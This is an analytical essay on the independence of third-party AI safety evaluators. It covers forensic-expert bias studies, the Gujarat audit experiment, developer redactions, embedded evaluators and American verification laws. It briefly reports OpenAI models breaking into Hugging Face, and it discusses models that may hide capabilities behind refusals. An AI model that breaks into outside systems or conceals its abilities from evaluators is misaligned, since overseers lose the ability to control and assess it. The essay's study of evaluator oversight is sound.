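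Suppose a model fails 29 runs and succeeds in one because of a misconfigured router like the one in Zero Energy. Under the plan, the developer has to add safeguards. It may think this is too cautious, and it can publish the alternative analysis, which shows no successes in 29 runs. But it can't void the successful run without disclosing it and report that the model never succeeded.

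## Who pays, chooses and publishes: the independence of evaluators

A written plan restrains evaluators only if they are free to follow it and to publish what they find. A developer that hires an outside team may also set the team's deadline and remove passages from its report. The best experiments on how such arrangements affect experts' conclusions come from criminal justice and pollution control.

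### Experts who know which side hired them

Some American courts decide whether to keep sexually violent offenders confined after their sentences, and both sides can hire experts to score the risk of reoffending. The scores often favour the side that hired the expert. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that records of real cases can't show what causes this pattern. Working for one side may sway the experts, or lawyers may pick experts who already lean their way.

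*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested experts whom lawyers had not chosen. The researchers offered 118 experienced psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day training workshop in exchange for paid consulting work, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Weeks later, 108 experts scored offenders from the same case files. The researchers had led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

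Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The difference between the two groups' average scores reached 0.85 standard deviations (d = 0.85). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would rate the offender as more dangerous than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that prosecution experts scored three of the offenders about three points higher on average on a psychopathy checklist marked out of 40.

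The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias was much stronger on the more subjective of the two scoring systems. So an evaluator who records whether an AI model recovered a password hash probably has less room for bias than one who judges whether the model could replace a researcher.

Experts can still interpret an objective score to suit their side. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, asked 109 evaluators how they reported results from a standard risk scale. Those who usually worked for the prosecution were more likely to report ten-year reoffending rates and rates from high-risk groups, while those who usually worked for the defence put more emphasis on uncertainty. Evaluators employed by state agencies reported results more like the prosecution's experts did,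 according to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*. Working for the government did not make them neutral, though a survey can't show whether the job changed their reporting habits or attracted people who already had them.

These findings may not fully apply to AI evaluation. Most AI evaluators do not face an expert hired by an opponent, and some of the forensic experts showed no bias. But *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes two causes of bias that could also affect AI evaluators. Being hired can make experts feel part of a team, and they may then focus on evidence that supports the team's position. An evaluator who works beside a company's staff for months has more time to develop this loyalty than an expert who meets an attorney once.

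Good intentions do little to protect against bias. According to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic evaluators see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves, and name willpower and introspection as remedies.

### The same auditors under different rules

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm they chose and paid. Some audits cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the pollution readings, so some auditors were presumably making readings up.

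Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The researchers randomly assigned half of all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to the new system. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a flat fee from a central pool. A technical agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy in these checks.

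Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. The new rules reduced that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6 per cent. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. But the researchers introduced all the changes together, and the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy separately improved their reporting.

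The old system already included safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. These rules did not prevent widespread false reporting while the plants chose and paid their auditors.

The experiment is less useful as a model for checking AI evaluators' accuracy. A technician can check a pollution reading by returning to the factory within a couple of weeks and measuring the same pollutant at the same place. A second team of AI evaluators can rerun a test to check whether the first team reported it honestly. But if both teams use the same weak tools, they will agree on a score that is too low, and paying them for agreement would reward that mistake.

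Random assignment would also achieve less in AI, where a handful of evaluators would repeatedly assess the same few developers. The factories probably cut their pollution because the regulator punished the worst offenders, so an honest report about an AI model may change little if nobody can act on it. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries.

### Five powers over an evaluator

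An evaluator can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. A charity that takes no money from a developer still depends on it for access to an unreleased model. The main powers are choosing the evaluator, paying, deciding on access and time, controlling publication, and ending the work. In AI they are currently divided roughly like this:

| Power | Evaluators invited case by case | Evaluators embedded in a company | Government institutes |
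|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluator | The company | The company | The government |
| Paying | Often the company | No settled system | Taxpayers |
| Deciding on access and time | The company | The company, though it has promised much more | The company, unless the model's weights are public |
| Controlling publication | The company can usually remove confidential material | Anthropic can approve new evaluators' reports; OpenAI can remove confidential material | Officials |
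| Ending the work | The company | The company | Officials, or a company that withdraws access |

Government institutes don't need developers' money, but officials have most of the powers a paying client would have. The White House dismissed CAISI's director after four days and reportedly halted the centre's publications, so public funding alone did not protect it from its own government.

#### What invited evaluators have been able to publish

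Developers have often given outside evaluators limited information and very little time. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how its models broke into Hugging Face in July. They needed six days over three visits and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

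OpenAI removed non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that in some drafting and redaction decisions, they took into account the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. It remains unproven that the report's conclusions changed.

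When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it limited this problem by publishing both its original review and an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections. It listed the differences between the two and recommended the original.

METR has also published conclusions that Anthropic might not have wanted. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This one disagreement is good evidence that METR was not merely approving what it read, though it doesn't show how a company would treat an evaluator it had never wanted to invite.

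### The promise to embed evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". At the end of the month, the leading American developers signed the White House accord, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The accord is voluntary and doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

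The companies were less generous in private negotiations, according to two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. They worried that someone working inside one company might carry its secrets to a rival. Proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time.

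Both precautions could protect real secrets, but they would also make evaluators less independent. Staff may be less frank in an interview if a colleague is watching, and an evaluator who can't work for a second developer loses more if the first one ends the contract.

By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed. The company told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, had not yet settled what it could see or how it would report. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

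Approval rights over new evaluators' reports are a serious weakness. A new firm has the most to lose from an early dispute, and it would learn from its first reports what Anthropic will accept. Anthropic could instead limit the firm's access to the most sensitive information until it trusts the firm, while leaving it free to publish its conclusions about what it has seen.

Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October. The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR will publish its results, and that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they assess nor depend on it financially. In the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 春夏冬 (2026) reports that six METR staff received Anthropic hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

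#### A free conclusion with missing evidence

A METR study published on 5 November shows how much control a company can keep without a veto. METR had access to Anthropic's data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that using AI in research probably caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

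Anthropic had published an acceleration of 1.7 times in one of its system cards. METR, which had inside access, used the company's own benchmark index and calculated 1.9 times, partly because it could include models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is well within the margin of error, but small changes near a doubling matter because Anthropic's policy has treated a doubling caused by AI as crossing a capability threshold.

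In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore can't check most of the reasoning behind those conclusions. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

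Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his defence that the evidence was commercially valuable and could worsen the risks by helping other developers go faster. He also stressed that METR had begun this work before the embedding programme and separately from it.

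His safety argument is plausible, but it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and the public can't tell which redactions each reason would justify. A second evaluator with access to the full evidence could examine both the redactions and METR's interpretation, which METR describes as very uncertain. Without one, readers have to trust METR, which Anthropic chose, instead of Anthropic itself. That is still an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a particular answer.

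#### Employees who talk to evaluators

Evaluators also depend on AI company employees who will tell them where to look. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

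Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators could miss the most useful information even with excellent formal access, whatever OpenAI's reason for the dismissals. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter in which evaluators ask for broad access, control of their own findings and protection from retaliation. Protecting only evaluators would leave the employees they interview unprotected.

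### What American laws would require

Several American states and members of Congress want to formalise outside evaluation by creating independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets specified standards for safety and other risks. Some of the laws require developers to undergo an evaluation, while others only set rules for who may call themselves a qualified evaluator.

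The details below come from Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a paper published in November:

| Measure | Status | Does it require evaluations? | Who qualifies or licenses evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | No | A state agency |
| California AB 1405 | Law, September 2026 | No; auditors must register by 2029 | A state agency keeps the register |
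| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | No; a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs | The state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Yes; yearly for large frontier developers from 2028 | No body named |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law, April 2026 | No; it commissions a study of IVOs | Not applicable |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | No | The state attorney general |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | It outlines audits twice a year | Mainly CAISI |
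| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Yes; every six months for very large frontier developers | The Commerce Department |

California's SB 813 has attracted attention as the first state framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs), but developers are free to ignore it. An organisation earns its designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. The law might help customers and insurers recognise competent evaluators, and it could create a supply of evaluators that later laws could rely on.

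Illinois does the reverse. Its law requires audits for catastrophic risk by auditors who are competent and financially independent of the developers, but it doesn't name a body to choose them. If developers choose the auditors, the system will resemble Gujarat's before the experiment, when audits were compulsory and the auditors were qualified but wanted repeat business from their clients.

The federal proposals would have CAISI or the Commerce Department license evaluators. An administration that disliked an evaluator's findings could then threaten the evaluator's licence instead of editing its reports. Private evaluators would be independent of developers but not necessarily of politicians. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to protect the licensing body from political changes, and that the body need not be part of government.

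Lawmakers also have to decide whether careless evaluators can be sued. The Great American AI Act would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This would stop developers from using the courts to punish unwelcome findings, but it would also remove one penalty for careless favourable ones. Connecticut lets companies use verification as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives them another reason to want a favourable result.

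### Making developers pay without letting them choose

Kalkar and colleagues want developers to fund evaluations through a compulsory pool. They compare the present arrangement with the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first refused the top rating.

Under their proposal, a separately governed administrator would collect fees from developers, choose a qualified IVO and pay it. Developers could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not choose a replacement. IVOs would be paid for completing agreed stages, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. They could not sell the developer advice on fixing the problems they found. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the developers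 nor the original evaluator could veto.

Parts of this plan have precedents. American drug companies pay fees that fund the government's review of their trials. Public companies fund the board that oversees their auditors, although they still hire the auditors themselves. Gujarat's experiment is a closer test of central payment and assignment, and its results support Kalkar and colleagues' plan. However, Gujarat used random assignment, while the plan uses rotation or competitive bidding. Bidding would help match evaluators to difficult work, but the people who judge the bids could favour evaluators whose opinions they share.

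#### When the evidence is insufficient

Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding. Suppose a developer gives an IVO only the public version of a model, which refuses most hacking requests. The tests don't show that the model can hack, but the IVO can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or is refusing to use it. If the only findings are pass and fail, the developer may get a pass by withholding the unrestricted version. With a third option, the IVO can report what it asked for, what it did not receive, and which conclusion it couldn't reach as a result.

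Before testing, the evaluator would write down the question, the methods and the evidence needed, and a separate body would check that the requests were proportionate. Disputes over access would go to an arbitration authority whose decisions would be binding. Today, a developer can refuse access without explaining itself to anyone.

A finding of "insufficient evidence" would not by itself make a developer cooperate. A company that expects a bad result might prefer this finding if it can release the model either way. Kalkar and colleagues leave the decision about release to regulators and courts, because they think evaluators should provide evidence and not verdicts. A regulator could require the same safeguards after this finding as after a bad one, at least when the developer had withheld something it could have supplied. If the rule also applied when no method could answer the question,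 it would penalise developers for the immaturity of the science.

Under the proposal, the public might also learn less than it does now from METR. The licensing body would see the full report, but the public would get only a structured statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limitations, plus anonymous summaries across many evaluations. This would protect secrets but require the public to trust the licensing body.

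Most of the necessary institutions don't exist yet. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, which could benefit from a compulsory market. Their financial interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, but they would want others to disclose a similar interest.

### What money can't fix

A pooled fund can't remove biases that evaluators already have. The Center for Democracy & Technology, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, found that many evaluators share social networks and ways of thinking about AI risk with employees of frontier developers, and warned of an ideological "monoculture".

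Such beliefs could bias an evaluator's conclusions in either direction, even without a financial incentive. An evaluator who joined the field out of fear of catastrophe may accept an alarming result too quickly, while one who thinks regulation will hold back useful technology may be too ready to explain it away. Commitments to a political party or to national competition could have similar effects.

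Shared backgrounds can also affect which questions evaluators ask. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that developers' own testers, mostly adult technical professionals, look for failures they can imagine from their own position. An independent team with the same background could miss the same failures.

Kalkar and colleagues think evaluators concentrate too much on catastrophes and too little on everyday harms, and they don't want to leave evaluation to one "ideological camp". That is a reasonable argument about priorities, but an evaluator who shares it could be as selective as one who worries mainly about extinction. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators have values, but ask them not to let those values determine their findings in advance.

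Financial conflicts are easier to manage than ideological ones because outsiders can define and check them. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer, or whose close relative does, can stay out of the evaluation. A similar rule for political opinions would be hard to write and could exclude most people who know enough to do the work. The paper therefore calls for research on when ideological commitments and working conditions change evaluators' judgements, and on what would reduce the effect. Researchers could start with a version of Murrie's experiment in which they record many evaluators' beliefs about AI risk, then give them all the same logs and vary who they think commissioned the work.

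#### Choosing evaluators who disagree

Using several evaluators is the most obvious remedy, but it works only if their errors differ. Suppose the correct probability that a model has a dangerous ability, given the evidence, is t. Evaluator i gives the estimate:

t + b + eᵢ

Here b is the bias that all the evaluators share, and eᵢ is evaluator i's own error. If the individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, averaging the results of four evaluators halves that to 6 but leaves b unchanged. If all four share a bias of 10 points toward overstating the danger, their average will vary less than a single result but will still be about 10 points too high.

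Two evaluators who lean one way and two who lean the other could cancel out part of the bias, but only if the leanings are equally strong, and nobody knows how to measure that. Averaging their judgements could even make the answer worse if one pair is nearly right and the other badly wrong. Asking each evaluator to explain which evidence leads them to disagree is more useful. Whoever chooses the evaluators also needs oversight, since officials can choose dissenters from only one side, as the organisers of Team B did.

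#### Disclosure and protected dissent

Disclosure helps readers notice when an evaluator had a reason to prefer one answer, but they still have to judge how far to adjust the result. Readers who learn that an evaluator has campaigned for a pause in AI development might ignore a sound test, or trust a reassuring finding more because it went against the evaluator's apparent preference. Evaluators can make disclosure more useful by publishing the forecasts they made before the test, as well as listing their jobs and investments.

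Protected dissent preserves disagreements that a single agreed conclusion would hide. After the CIA director deleted the original judgement from the 1969 Soviet estimate, a State Department footnote preserved the disagreement. An AI evaluator could have a similar right to attach a signed disagreement to the published report, with protection from dismissal for using it. Kalkar and colleagues' system would keep unresolved disputes between a developer and an evaluator visible in the assessment record. Extending this to disputes within the evaluation team would help when the team's leader is the source of the pressure.

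#### Terms of office and a duty to publish

Fixed terms can protect evaluators from dismissal, but only if the terms are guaranteed. Gujarat's three-year limit could stop a firm from growing too close to one factory, but it was only a maximum, so the factory could still replace the firm sooner. An evaluator who might deliver bad news needs a guaranteed term, with dismissal only for stated reasons such as misconduct. Kalkar and colleagues propose fixed terms for the committee that assigns evaluations, where one sympathetic member could affect many reports.

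A longer fixed term also protects an evaluator who turns out to be ideologically committed or incompetent. Staggering the terms of several committee members would make it harder for one government or company to replace everyone, without leaving any one person in charge for long.

A duty to publish most directly addresses selective publication. A law could set a date by which the evaluator must publish its question, its conclusion, the evidence it could not obtain, and a description of every important redaction. A second evaluator, chosen by neither the developer nor the first evaluator, could read the full version and publish its own view of whether the redactions were necessary. The first evaluator could withhold information that would help an attacker, but it would still have to disclose that the evaluation took place and what it concluded. If CAISI had been under such a duty in June, officials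 could not have stopped its reports with a private instruction. They would have needed a legal exemption or a change in the law.
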